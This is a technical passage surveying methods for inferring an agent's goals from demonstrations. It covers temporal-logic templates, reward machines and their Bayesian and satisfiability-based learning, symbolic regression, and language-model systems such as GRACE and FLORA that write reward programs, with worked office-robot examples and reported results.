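Shah and colleagues' three kinds of clause form a template, a fixed form with blanks to fill. For the office robot, the blanks are whether to forbid decorations, which of the two places to require, and which order to impose, if any. That makes 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 candidates. The one nearest the intended goal, G ¬d ∧ F c ∧ F o ∧ (¬o U c), has size 14 when written out in full. The unrestricted office grammar generates about 100 billion expressions of size 13 alone.

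The speed advantage also appeared in practice. Shah and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from their candidates, which took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with fifty. A rival program that built formulas one clause at a time took 33 minutes to reach three clauses. With a limit of five clauses, it had not finished after 24 hours.

The template cannot express some ordinary goals. Its order clause forbids the robot from entering the office before it reaches the machine. The intended goal, F(c ∧ F o), allows the robot to pass through the office on its way to the coffee, and no way of filling the blanks permits that while still requiring a visit to the office afterwards. The template also has no "or" for a robot that would accept coffee or tea, and no clause for "then stay there", one of the rival goals that fit the original trip. An author can add any of these by defining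 a new atom, but only after thinking of the goal. Even unrestricted LTLf cannot express some goals, such as visiting a place an even number of times.

When the true goal falls outside the template, the method gives no warning. The size principle selects the strictest available formula that the demonstrations mostly satisfy, and that formula may look reasonable. In both the simulation and the dinner-table task, the template could express the true goal, so Shah and colleagues' results show how well the method fills in the template but not what it does when the template can't express the goal.

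## Goals written as reward machines

A reward machine limits how much of the past a goal can depend on, whereas a template limits the form of a formula. The machine has a finite set of nodes and a table with a row for each node and a column for each label, which is the set of atoms true at one step. Each cell of the table gives the next node and a reward. The machine begins at a fixed start node. At every step of a trace, it finds the cell for its current node and the current label, outputs the reward and moves to the next node. Each way of filling in the table is a candidate goal.

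This is the machine for the office robot, with three nodes. Every reward is 0 except the one shown.

| Node | {} | {c} | {o} | {d} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee (start) | stay | go to Coffee | stay | go to Finished |
| Coffee | stay | stay | go to Finished, reward 1 | go to Finished |
| Finished | stay | stay | stay | stay |

On the trace {}, {c}, {}, {}, {o}, the machine stays at No coffee for the first step, moves to Coffee on the second, waits there for two steps, and then moves to Finished and gives a reward of 1. A robot that passes through the office on its way to the coffee stays at No coffee, so it can still earn the reward. The temporal-logic template could not express this. The machine differs from the formula F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d in one respect. It gives the reward on delivery, so a robot that breaks a decoration afterwards keeps its reward, while the formula counts that trip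 as a failure.

A reward machine with two nodes can reward an agent for visiting a place an even number of times, which LTLf cannot express. A machine can also contain a loop, which suits a guard who patrols the same rooms for ever, and it can give different rewards for different outcomes. But a machine with a finite number of nodes can only count up to a fixed limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine can treat two histories differently only if a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns over sequences, separates them. A reward machine therefore cannot express "visit the machine exactly as often as the office".

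### Combining the machine with the map

The machine's reward depends on the past, but the product construction makes it an ordinary reward by treating the pair (s, u), where s is the robot's square and u is the machine's node, as a single state. Its transition probabilities are

P((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if the table sends node u to node u′ on the label of s′, and 0 otherwise

and the reward for the step is the one in that cell of the table.

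For the office robot, the product is like a building with three copies of the floor plan stacked on top of each other. Stepping onto the coffee machine on the ground floor takes the robot to the same square one floor up. Entering the office gives a reward of 0 on the ground floor and 1 on the middle floor. The office map in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* has 12 × 9 = 108 squares, so its product with this machine has 324 states. In the product, the reward depends only on the current step, and Toro Icarte and colleagues show that every policy has the same expected return there as on the original map with the machine running alongside.

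An observer can therefore use any method designed for ordinary rewards, including the Boltzmann rule. However, the observer sees the robot's square but not the state of its reward machine. The observer has to work out that state by running the trace through a candidate machine, and different candidates can put the same robot in different states.

### Counting the machines

With n nodes, m labels and k possible rewards, the table has n × m cells, and each cell has n choices of next node and k choices of reward. The number of machines is

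(nk)^(nm)

For the office robot, n = 3, m = 4 and k = 2, which gives 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, machines. Roughly half of these are duplicates, because swapping the names of the two nodes other than the start doesn't change the goal.

The number of possible machines rises steeply with the number of nodes, labels and reward values. Four labels are enough only if no two atoms are ever true together. If the three atoms can be true in any combination, there are eight labels and the count is 6²⁴, or about 5 × 10¹⁸. If the office had a second coffee machine whose stronger coffee earned a reward of 2, the task would need four nodes, five labels and three reward values, and the count would be 12²⁰, or about 4 × 10²¹.

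### Learning a machine from observed rewards

Most research on learning reward machines assumes that the learner can see the rewards. Suppose entering the office earned a reward of 1 at the end of {}, {c}, {}, {}, {o} and 0 at the end of {}, {}, {o}. One table cell cannot contain both rewards, so the two histories must have led to different nodes before the robot entered the office. Enough contradictions of this kind determine how many nodes the machine needs and how they connect.

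In *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Toro Icarte and colleagues search for the machine that best divides a task into stages, each of which an agent can handle without memory. Xu and colleagues (2020) alternate between learning a machine and learning a policy for it. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, allow for noisy rewards and use constraint solving to find the smallest machine that fits. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* deals with noisy labels instead. Its learner receives traces marked as ending in success, failure or neither, and scores a machine by its length plus a penalty for each trace it misclassifies. When the agent produces a trace that the current machine probably misclassifies, the program learns a new machine. Agents trained this way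 did about as well as agents with hand-written machines.

A learner can ask questions instead of observing rewards. In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the learner proposes a sequence of subgoals, and a demonstrator carries it out and reports whether it completed the task. The learner builds an automaton from the answers and combines it with the map to infer a reward. On the most complicated navigation tasks, agents trained this way were at least nine times as likely to succeed as agents trained by methods that didn't infer the task's structure. But Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) point out in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* that the yes-or-no answers are another form of reward information.

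In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022), a person writes the machine's structure but leaves the reward values blank, and a program infers them from an expert's demonstrations. The person can also restrict the values, for example by requiring two rewards to add up to no more than zero, which could stop an agent from gaining reward by repeatedly doing and undoing something. In a task that involved finding a key and unlocking a door, agents trained with the inferred values learned faster than agents trained with values the researchers chose by hand.

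An observer trying to infer an agent's goal usually knows neither the rewards nor the structure of its reward machine. Two recent methods infer both using only the agent's behaviour, the atoms and the labelling function.

### Scoring machines with Bayes' rule

Topper and colleagues extend inverse planning to reward machines. The evidence is a list of actions, each with the state in which the expert took it and the sequence of labels up to that point. To score a candidate machine, the method

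1. builds the product of the machine and the map;
2. computes Q for every action in every product state, where Q is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards;
3. runs each label sequence through the machine to find the node the expert would have been in;
4. multiplies together the Boltzmann probabilities of the expert's actions, computed from Q instead of the cost-to-go;
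5. multiplies the result by the machine's prior probability.

Scoring billions of machines this way is impractical, so the method searches by simulated annealing. It starts with a random table and repeatedly proposes a changed version. Changing one cell at a time left the search stuck, because escaping a poor machine often requires several changes at once. The researchers therefore gave every entry its own chance of changing, which they reduced as the search went on. The search moves from machine R₁ to machine R₂ with probability

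min(1, [P(actions | R₂) / P(actions | R₁)]^(1/T) × P(R₂) / P(R₁))

T is a "temperature" that starts very high and falls. Ordinary annealing would also raise the prior ratio to the power 1/T, but Topper and colleagues leave the prior ratio unchanged because thousands of actions would otherwise outweigh it. Each recorded action then counts as 1/T of an action. In the coffee task below, the expert's 10,000 actions end up with the weight of about 33. The final scores can therefore rank machines, but they aren't the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give.

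The prior favours simple tables. Each cell has a 3/5 chance of staying at the same node and a 3/4 chance of giving no reward, with the remaining probability shared equally among the alternatives. With three nodes and two reward values, a cell that moves to a particular other node is a third as probable as one that stays, and a cell that gives a reward of 1 is a third as probable as one that gives 0. The office machine needs two cells to enforce "no decorations", so this prior favours the version that ignores decorations by only 9 to 1, compared with 10,000 to 1 under the length prior for formulas. The notation for a robot's goals therefore greatly affects how strongly an observer doubts that the robot cares about decorations.

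Topper and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each on a small map. The first is the recharging task of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, which forbids recharging while wet. The second is the office robot's coffee task. The third adds a second coffee machine and gives a reward of 1 for delivering weak coffee and 2 for strong coffee. For each task, the researchers ran the search three times and kept the best reward machine. They then trained an agent on that reward machine and measured how much of the true reward it earned.

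| Task | Nodes | Recorded episodes | Machines tried per run | Expert's average reward | Trained agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | 3 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Two kinds of coffee | 4 | 300 | 10,000 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The agent could beat the expert because the expert's actions were noisy. For the coffee task, the method found exactly the right machine after trying a few thousand of at least 2.2 billion possible machines.

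The other two machines contained mistakes that don't show up in the rewards. The recharging machine rewarded the agent for recharging while wet. The expert rarely did this, so the demonstrations contained little evidence against it, and the mistake didn't lower the trained agent's reward because its best route avoided the water. The 2017 method had learned the rule against recharging while wet, but from demonstrations a person gave to teach it. In the machine for two kinds of coffee, breaking a decoration while carrying strong coffee led to the node for weak coffee instead of ending the task. An agent following that machine would still avoid decorations. On a different map, either mistake could lead to the wrong behaviour.

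The method must also be given the number of nodes and the possible reward values in advance, and both are substantial hints. "Both places in any order, no decorations", one of the rivals that fit the office robot's trip, needs four nodes, because the machine has to record which place the robot visited first. An observer who fixes the number at three rules it out. An observer told that the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 knows that there are two grades of success. Topper and colleagues suggest a search that could change the number of nodes as it goes, but they haven't built one.

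### Inferring nodes from changes in behaviour

Like the methods with observed rewards, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay's *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) uses contradictions, but it finds them in the agent's choices. An agent in the product chooses its actions according to its square and its node. If it acts differently in the same square after two histories, those histories must have led to different nodes.

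The office robot's trip contains an example. The robot started next to the coffee machine, stepped left onto it, and stepped back. It was then in its original square, but this time it went down. The histories {} and ({}, {c}, {}) must end at different nodes if the two choices reflect a difference in the robot's policy and not chance.

Shehab and colleagues turn such pairs into a satisfiability problem. As in Neider and Gavran's search for formulas, the search starts with one node and adds another whenever the solver finds no solution. At each size, the program takes these steps:

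1. For every node i, label k and node j, create a variable that is true if label k takes the machine from i to j.
2. Require exactly one such j for each i and k.
3. For every pair of histories after which the agent behaves differently in some state, require the machine to end at different nodes.

To write the last constraint, let Bₖ be a table of zeros and ones with a 1 in row i and column j if label k takes node i to node j. After the labels k₁, …, kₗ, the position of the single 1 in the vector

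Bₖₗᵀ … Bₖ₁ᵀ e₁

gives the machine's node, where e₁ marks the start. The constraint says that the vectors for the two histories have no 1 in the same place.

One node can't satisfy the constraint from the office robot's trip, so the solver moves on to two. There are 16 ways to fill in the {} and {c} columns of a two-node table, and four satisfy the constraint. The researchers offer an optional rule for tasks in which the time spent somewhere doesn't matter. Under this rule, if a label takes the machine to a node, repeating the label keeps it there. Adding the rule leaves one possibility, in which {c} takes the machine from the first node to the second and {} changes nothing. These entries match the robot's real machine for those two nodes.

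The solver finds only the connections between nodes. A second step finds the rewards by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the product, where the reward can depend only on the node and the label.

#### How much history is enough

A policy covers infinitely many histories, but Shehab and colleagues prove that the observer needs only those up to a length of

|S| × u²

where |S| is the number of states in the environment and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. The result is then policy-equivalent to the true machine, meaning that it leads an optimal agent to the same behaviour in that environment. The proof runs the true machine and the learned one side by side. Together with the environment they have at most |S| × u² combined states, so any longer history must return to a combined state it has already passed through. Cutting out the loop gives a shorter history that ends in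 the same place. If the learned machine wrongly merged two long histories, it would therefore also merge two short ones, and the constraints already forbid that.

The limit is conservative. For an agent that patrols four rooms in order on a 16-square grid, with a four-node machine, it is 16 × 4² = 256 steps, but six were enough in the experiment. In all four experiments below, the researchers computed the agent's exact policy and gave it to the algorithm.

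| Task | States | Length of history | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms in order | 16 | 6 | True machine |
| Patrol four rooms with a hallway between them | 9 | 9 | True machine |
| Stack blocks in three arrangements, in order | 60 | 9 | True machine |
| Stack blocks in two arrangements, in order, avoiding a forbidden one | 60 | 8 | Over 1,000 machines with four nodes, or one smaller machine with three |

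The "true machine" in the table includes versions with the nodes renamed. The hallway required longer histories because the agent took more steps to reach each stage of the patrol. In the last task, the robot acts at random after it succeeds or fails, so its actions don't distinguish those two nodes. The table for the office robot can use a single Finished node for the same reason.

### From a known policy to a few recordings

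The guarantee applies to an observer who knows the probability of every action after every history, including histories that the agent would almost never produce. Recordings give only individual actions, and only after the histories that occurred. Suppose the office robot follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. In its starting square, it would step left about 71 per cent of the time before fetching coffee and about 10 per cent afterwards. An observer would need several trips to be confident of that difference, which concerns only one square and one pair of histories. The number of histories grows exponentially with their length. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), a follow-up that also learns the labels, reports 382,000 sequences of squares, each only nine steps long, for a patrol task. It also lists robustness to finite data as an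 open question for its method.

For the version with known labels, the 2025 paper offers a partial solution. It estimates the policy by counting actions and uses a statistical test to decide which differences are real. Since some of those decisions will be wrong, it replaces the satisfiability problem with a weighted one, in which the solver may break some constraints for a penalty. The paper tests this on simulated 20-step recordings of the task with three block arrangements.

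| Recordings | Pairs of histories found | Machines that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84 | 24 |
| 3,000 | 226 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 304 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1,965 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,242 | 2 |

The last two machines are both the true one, under different names. Five thousand recordings reduced the candidates to the true machine and one rival that differed in a single transition, but ruling out that rival took far more data.

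The task with the forbidden arrangement was harder still. A thousand recordings left four machines, and so did a million. In the remaining rival, the forbidden arrangement is harmless once the robot has completed the first stage. Ruling it out would require recordings in which the robot breaks the rule and then returns to the first arrangement. These are rare because the robot acts at random after breaking the rule. Topper and colleagues' method failed to learn the rule about recharging while wet for a similar reason. A competent agent seldom breaks its own prohibitions, so its behaviour gives little evidence of them.

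Shehab and colleagues also applied the method to 200 recordings, each 22 steps long, of real, thirsty mice in a maze. With at most two nodes, the method found a single machine, in which a mouse first heads for the water and then changes its behaviour after drinking. That structure is sensible for a thirsty mouse, but the rewards fit much less well. The policy they imply was at a distance of 2.66 from the one estimated from the recordings, compared with 2.97 for a policy of moving at random. Allowing a third node did not help. The mice had never visited most of the states, and the researchers note that real behaviour generally doesn't match the assumed model of a nearly optimal agent. The recordings therefore support the two-stage structure better than they support any particular rewards for the stages.

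## Goals written as code or as formulas

A short program can reward a robot for visiting the coffee machine exactly as often as the office, which no reward machine can do. The program adds one to a counter for each visit to the coffee machine, subtracts one for each visit to the office, and gives a reward if the counter is zero when the trip ends. Programs can also measure distances, do arithmetic and read text, so an observer who writes candidate goals as code rules out very few goals in advance.

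Finding the right program is correspondingly harder. Program induction from behaviour needs a language that defines the legal programs, a score for how well each program explains the behaviour, and a way to search for programs that score highly. Existing methods differ mainly in how much of the program a person writes beforehand.

### Templates with blanks

The search is smallest when only the numbers are missing. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, the forerunner of their work on reward machines, Zhou and Li (2021) also have a person write the structure and leave the reward amounts blank, but the structure is a program instead of a machine. In their main example, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal tile. The template has five blanks, for reaching the goal, unlocking the door, closing the door, picking up the key and dropping it. The program can look back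 over the trajectory, so it penalizes the agent for dropping the key only if it hasn't yet unlocked the door. The person can again restrict the blanks, for example by requiring that no event gets a larger reward than reaching the goal.

Demonstrations then supply the numbers. A candidate program with total reward R(τ) for a trajectory τ makes that trajectory more probable by a factor proportional to exp(R(τ)). The method looks for amounts that make the favoured trajectories look like the demonstrations:

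1. Keep a bell-shaped probability distribution over the blanks, and draw several sets of values from it.
2. Train a neural network, called a discriminator, to tell the demonstrations from an agent's trajectories.
3. Shift the distribution towards values that make the discriminator's job harder.
4. Train the agent on the most probable program, and repeat.

With ten demonstrations, agents learned the key-and-door task in fewer steps than agents that received a reward only at the goal, and a single demonstration worked as well as ten. Two methods that learn a neural-network reward from the same demonstrations failed almost completely. The completed programs also worked on larger maps, including a maze of up to nine rooms after training on two. The maze task needed more demonstrations, and performance dropped sharply with fewer than six.

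To measure what the demonstrations contributed, Zhou and Li also filled the blanks with random numbers that met the restrictions. In the key-and-door task, these programs still beat the goal-only reward, though numbers inferred from the demonstrations did better. In a harder task with a corridor of rooms, the random numbers did worse than the goal-only reward. The demonstrations therefore mattered, but the template already contained most of the goal, because its author had listed the relevant events and knew what the expert was trying to do. The tests measure how fast an agent learns from the completed program, so they don't show whether the inferred numbers match anything the expert valued.

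### Searching over formulas

Symbolic regression also does not fix the formula's structure in advance. It searches over arithmetic expressions, usually with an evolutionary algorithm that alters and recombines them, and balances each expression's error against its length.

Suppose the office robot earns ten points for each delivery and loses one for each broken decoration, and an observer somehow knows its totals. On four trips it makes no deliveries, one, two and three, and it breaks one decoration on each of the last two. The totals are 0, 10, 19 and 29. If the formula may use numbers, the two counts, and adding, subtracting and multiplying, the best ones are:

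| Size | Best formula | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 | 115 |
| 3 | 9.64 × deliveries | 0.05 |
| 5 | 10 × deliveries − breakages | 0 |

Symbolic regression programs often return a list like this one. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023), for instance, reports a search that produced formulas of varying complexity for a neural network's policy. The user then decides how much error to accept. In this example, a user who accepts an error of 0.05 gets a robot that gives no weight to decorations.

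The example also assumes that reward values are known. Symbolic regression needs output values to fit, but an observer of behaviour sees only states and actions. Researchers have therefore mostly applied it to other parts of reinforcement learning. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes using it to fit policies and value functions (the expected return from each state). A researcher can compute the outputs of both from a trained agent.

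Few studies have recovered reward formulas from trajectories alone. *Generalized Inverse Optimal Control and its Application in Biology* (2024) describes the goal of inferring every symbolic and numerical unknown in an agent's problem, including its constraints, from time series. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) generate polynomial terms from the state variables, such as a position squared or a position times a speed, and keep the terms whose totals correlate best with the probability of the trajectories. The resulting rewards captured the expert's policy on several control tasks. The method produces a readable formula, but always a weighted sum of terms from a prepared list.

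*OptScientist* (Ma, Liang and Zhu, 2026) gives a stronger result for single choices, handling the missing rewards in two stages. First, a neural network learns a score for every option in every context, assuming that people or systems choose by the Boltzmann rule. Then symbolic regression looks for a short formula that reproduces the network's scores. The method picks the smallest formula whose error is close to the lowest. It also deletes any additive term that depends only on the context, since such a term is the same for every option and can't affect the choice.

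Ma and colleagues tested this method on 99 problems made from physics equations. In one, the formula is (T₂ − T₁)/d, the two temperatures are the context, and a noisy chooser picks the thickness d to make the result large. The method ranked the options in exactly the true order on 88 problems when the chooser had five options, and on 78 when the chooser could pick any value in a range. With small errors added to the recorded contexts, the counts were 92 and 76.

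A formula can rank the options correctly and still be wrong. For example, maximising 1/d gives the same ranking of positive thicknesses as maximising −d. But the recovered choice probabilities were also close to the true ones, which is stronger evidence than a matching ranking, and the example formulas printed in the paper match the originals after rearrangement.

The same system also produced a formula for people who repeatedly chose between two gambles. An option's score is its value, minus a penalty if it differs from the person's previous choice, plus a term for what it would have paid in the previous round. With five numerical constants, the formula predicted 82.9 per cent of held-out choices, while the best models, some with thousands of parameters, reached about 83 per cent. The system did not discover all of the formula's ingredients, because a language model had first used the scientific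 literature to propose variables such as expected value and forgone payoffs. The data also can't show whether the penalty reflects a dislike of switching or just a habit of repeating choices, which is not a goal.

Goals are harder to infer from trajectories than from single choices because the value of a move depends on what comes after it. A score equal to minus the number of moves left explains every step the office robot takes. But a formula for that score would describe distances on this map, and adding a wall would make it wrong. To recover the goal itself, the observer has to separate the reward from the planning, as inverse planning does.

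### GRACE: a language model that revises reward programs

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use a language model to write and revise whole reward functions in Python. The input is a set of expert trajectories and a set of "negative" trajectories, usually from an agent that acts at random. In the experiments the language model received no description of the environment. The search runs as follows:

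1. The language model reads some of the states and writes an initial collection of programs, each of which takes a state and returns a number.
2. The system scores each program by how well it separates expert states from negative states.
3. It picks programs at random, favouring high scores. For each one it shows the language model the code, a sample of states that the program misjudged, and the rewards it gave them. The language model returns a revised program.
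4. The system keeps the best of the old and new programs and repeats steps 2 and 3, typically for 100 generations.
5. Optionally, it trains an agent on the best program, adds that agent's trajectories to the negative set, and goes back to step 2.

The score comes from an earlier method that used neural networks. For a program r,

score(r) = average of ln D(s) over expert states + average of ln(1 − D(s)) over negative states

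D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s))

where π(a | s) is the learning agent's probability of the action it took. D(s) is the estimated probability that state s came from the expert. If π(a | s) is 0.25, a reward of 2 gives D = 0.97 and a reward of −3 gives D = 0.17. A good program therefore gives high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the others.

Step 5 matters because an agent exploits loopholes in its reward. Suppose a program for the office robot rewards entering the office and ignores the coffee. An agent trained on it walks straight to the office. Its trajectories join the negative set, so the program now gives high rewards to negative states, and the language model receives the examples that expose the mistake. The drawback is that trajectories from an agent that has learned the task well also join the negative set. In the MuJoCo experiments described below, Sapora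 and colleagues changed the reward only when it scored badly on the new trajectories. They ran ten rounds of step 5 in those experiments and skipped it in the others, where they judged it unnecessary.

#### Grid-world tasks

BabyAI is a set of grid-world tasks with instructions such as "go to the red ball". The researchers gave GRACE 8 demonstrations per task and compared it with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's states from the agent's, and rewards the agent for reaching states that the network classifies as the expert's. The researchers gave GAIL 2,000 demonstrations per task because it scored near zero on most tasks with only 8. The table shows how often an agent succeeded after training on the true reward and on each learned reward, for some of the 20 tasks.

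| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Go to a door | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Pick up an object | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Open the door matching the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort two balls into two rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
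| One reward for all tasks | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

GRACE sometimes beat the true reward because the true reward gives credit only for success, while GRACE's programs often add partial credit. One of them gives 1/(1 + distance to the target) until the agent succeeds and 100 afterwards. Such reward shaping makes learning easier, so success rates depend both on how easy a reward is to learn from and on whether it describes the right goal.

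The researchers invented the three tasks marked "new" so that the language model could not have seen them in its training data. Two of these are poor tests of GRACE, since even agents trained on the true reward hardly ever succeeded. In the third, the matching door, the agent has to find the key, note its colour and open the door of that colour. GRACE's success rate on this task was less than half that of the true reward. Its strong results thus come from tasks that appear in public code, where the language model may have drawn on prior knowledge of them.

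#### Simulated bodies and phone apps

MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which an agent controls the joints of a body. The scores are the agent's average return under the true reward.

| Body | True reward | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,143 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,072 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 5,707 |
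| Humanoid | 6,455 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 5,809 |

GRACE matched or slightly beat GAIL at 200 demonstrations on three bodies, though scores often varied more between runs than between the two methods. It did worse than GAIL on the humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggles to reason about the long arrays of numbers that describe such a body. Each task took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

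The code for the hopper shows that a readable program need not state a goal. It gives a bonus when the first two numbers in the state are negative, with a comment that the expert's usually are, and it has similar lines for other numbers. The hopper's task is to move forward without falling, and these lines describe what the expert's body typically looks like while doing so. An observer who read them would learn how the expert differs from the negative examples, but not what the expert was trying to achieve.

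The program for setting a timer on an Android phone is much closer to a goal. It reads the requested time from the instruction and gives a reward of 0.2 for opening the timer tab and up to 0.7 for typing the right digits in order. Once the digits match, it gives 100. Anyone who reads the code can see that it counts the task as done even if nobody has started the timer, and can decide whether the user wanted that. The researchers used 8 to 12 demonstrations for each of three clock tasks, then trained agents on the learned rewards in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone.

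#### What a perfect score shows

On BabyAI and the Android data, GRACE's programs reached an accuracy of 1.0, which means only that they gave every expert state a higher reward than every negative state in the set. If the negative examples for the office robot are random walks that never reach the office, a program that rewards entering the office and a program that rewards it only if the robot got coffee first both have perfect accuracy.

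GRACE's failures fit this pattern. In the two-doors task, it often proposed a reward that ignored the order in which the agent opened the doors. In the sorting task, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls regardless of where they landed. Sapora and colleagues note that adding one relevant negative trajectory, such as the agent opening the doors in the wrong order, easily fixes such errors. But a person can choose that trajectory only after thinking of the rival goal. Otherwise, the system has to find it by training an agent on the faulty reward.

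The choice of negatives was especially important for Android. They came from other apps, such as the calendar and the calculator, so a program that only recognised the clock app could have distinguished them from the demonstrations. The system also uses the language model to sort the expert's own states into those that solve the task and those that don't, and treats the latter as negatives. The distinction between a finished timer and a half-set one therefore depends partly on the language model's judgement of what the task was.

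GRACE also returns a single program, although many programs may separate the same examples perfectly. Its score neither penalizes length nor rewards stricter goals, so it gives no principled reason to choose among them. Unlike *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, GRACE does not use a planner to check whether the expert's route was efficient for the proposed goal. An observer who wants to know which goals remain possible would need every surviving program and its probability, but GRACE keeps a population of 20 programs during the search and discards all except the best.

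### Writing a reward for a known goal

Eureka, a 2023 system that also uses a language model to evolve reward code, solves a different problem from GRACE. According to Sapora and colleagues, it evaluates each program with the true reward signal. Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, add that it starts from a description of the task and refines the code using feedback on performance. Eureka therefore begins with the goal and looks for a reward that teaches an agent to achieve it well, whereas an observer inferring a goal has neither the description nor the true score.

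Memery and Subr's own system likewise starts from a goal in ordinary language. It first learns small programs that detect events in a physics simulation, such as one ball rolling over an obstacle. It then writes reward programs in terms of those events and searches for actions that maximise the reward. Such a translator could help an observer turn a guess in words into something testable, but the observer would still have to come up with the guess.

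### Progress functions from video

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes FLORA, a system that learns reward programs for robot arms from five video demonstrations. A language model writes the program's structure and a numerical search fills in the missing values, so nobody has to write a template by hand.

FLORA first tracks points on the gripper and the relevant objects in three dimensions, and expresses their positions relative to the objects. A language model, GPT-4.1, divides the task into stages and labels every moment of each video with its stage. It then writes candidate programs that take the tracked points and output the current stage and a progress value. For each program, an optimiser adjusts the thresholds and weights to maximise a weighted sum of three quantities:

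- the share of moments at which the program's stage matches the label
- the rank correlation between the progress value and time
- the share of steps on which the resulting shaping reward is not negative

The optimiser uses three of the videos, and the other two are held out to test whether the programs generalise. The language model receives the results and revises the programs.

On a real robot arm, agents trained for 20 minutes with FLORA's rewards opened a box in all 20 attempts and inserted a peg in all 20. Agents trained with the strongest competing method, a neural reward model trained on a large collection of robot data plus the same demonstrations, succeeded 8 and 5 times. The researchers then reused the box-opening program, unchanged, on two unfamiliar boxes. After 30 minutes of practice, agents opened them in 18 and 17 of 20 attempts, while agents using the neural reward model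 never succeeded.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the program with a neural network that had the same inputs and training objective. They tested each version on successful, partly successful and random attempts, and measured how closely its ranking of the attempts matched the true ranking.

| Version | Correlation of progress with time | Ranking of attempts | Ranking, objects moved |
|---|---|---|---|
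| Program | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Neural network | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The network fitted the successful demonstrations slightly better but was much worse at recognising failures. With five examples, all of them successes, the restricted form of a program evidently supplies information that the data don't. Xu and colleagues also credit the program for FLORA's ability to generalise, but when the objects moved, its advantage in ranking shrank to 0.05. Removing the object-centred coordinates made twice as much difference, lowering the ranking score from 0.57 to 0.47.

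The score treats time as a measure of progress, which goes wrong when a task requires going backwards. A robot whose peg has jammed must pull it out before trying again, and FLORA's reward penalises the withdrawal. The score also goes wrong when the order of steps doesn't matter. If every demonstration attaches four table legs in the same sequence, the learned function discourages other, equally good sequences. An observer using the score on the office robot's trip would have the same problem with "both places in any order".

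FLORA also relies on a separate success signal during training instead of inferring what counts as success. The learned program only adds potential-based shaping, so a mistaken progress function can slow the robot's learning but can't change its goal.

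## When two different descriptions state the same goal

FLORA's progress reward makes the reward code much longer without changing the robot's goal, while two formulas that differ only in where the brackets go can state different goals. An observer who uses a grammar to list possible goals needs to know which of the millions of candidates are the same goal, and "the same goal" can mean four things.

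| Relation | What the two goals share | Example for the office robot | Can a new situation separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical equivalence | Their value on every possible trace | F F o and F o | No |
| Observational equivalence | Their values on the recorded traces | F(c ∧ F o) and F c ∧ F o, on the robot's one trip | Yes, a new recording |
| Policy equivalence | The optimal behaviour in one environment | F(c ∧ F o) and F o, if the only way to the office passes the machine | Yes, a new map |
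| Harmless reward transformation | The optimal behaviour in every environment | A delivery reward with or without potential shaping | No |

F F o and F o both mean that the robot will reach the office at some point. Whether two formulas are logically equivalent depends on which traces count as possible. In an example from ten Cate and colleagues, no finite trace satisfies G X p, because the last step has no next step, so the formula is equivalent to "false" over finite traces. Over infinite traces it is a sensible goal, requiring p to hold from the second step onwards.

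Observational equivalence is much weaker. The table below gives the value of three goals at each step of the robot's original trip, and of a shorter trip in which a robot goes to the office and then to the machine.

| Goal | {}, {c}, {}, {}, {o} | {}, {o}, {c} |
|---|---|---|
| F c (machine) | 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 |
| F c ∧ F o (both, in any order) | 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 |
| F(c ∧ F o) (machine, then office) | 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |

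On the original trip, all three goals have identical values at every step. On the reversed trip, each goal has a different row of values, and the first column shows that the trip satisfies every goal except "machine, then office".

### The same goal on one map

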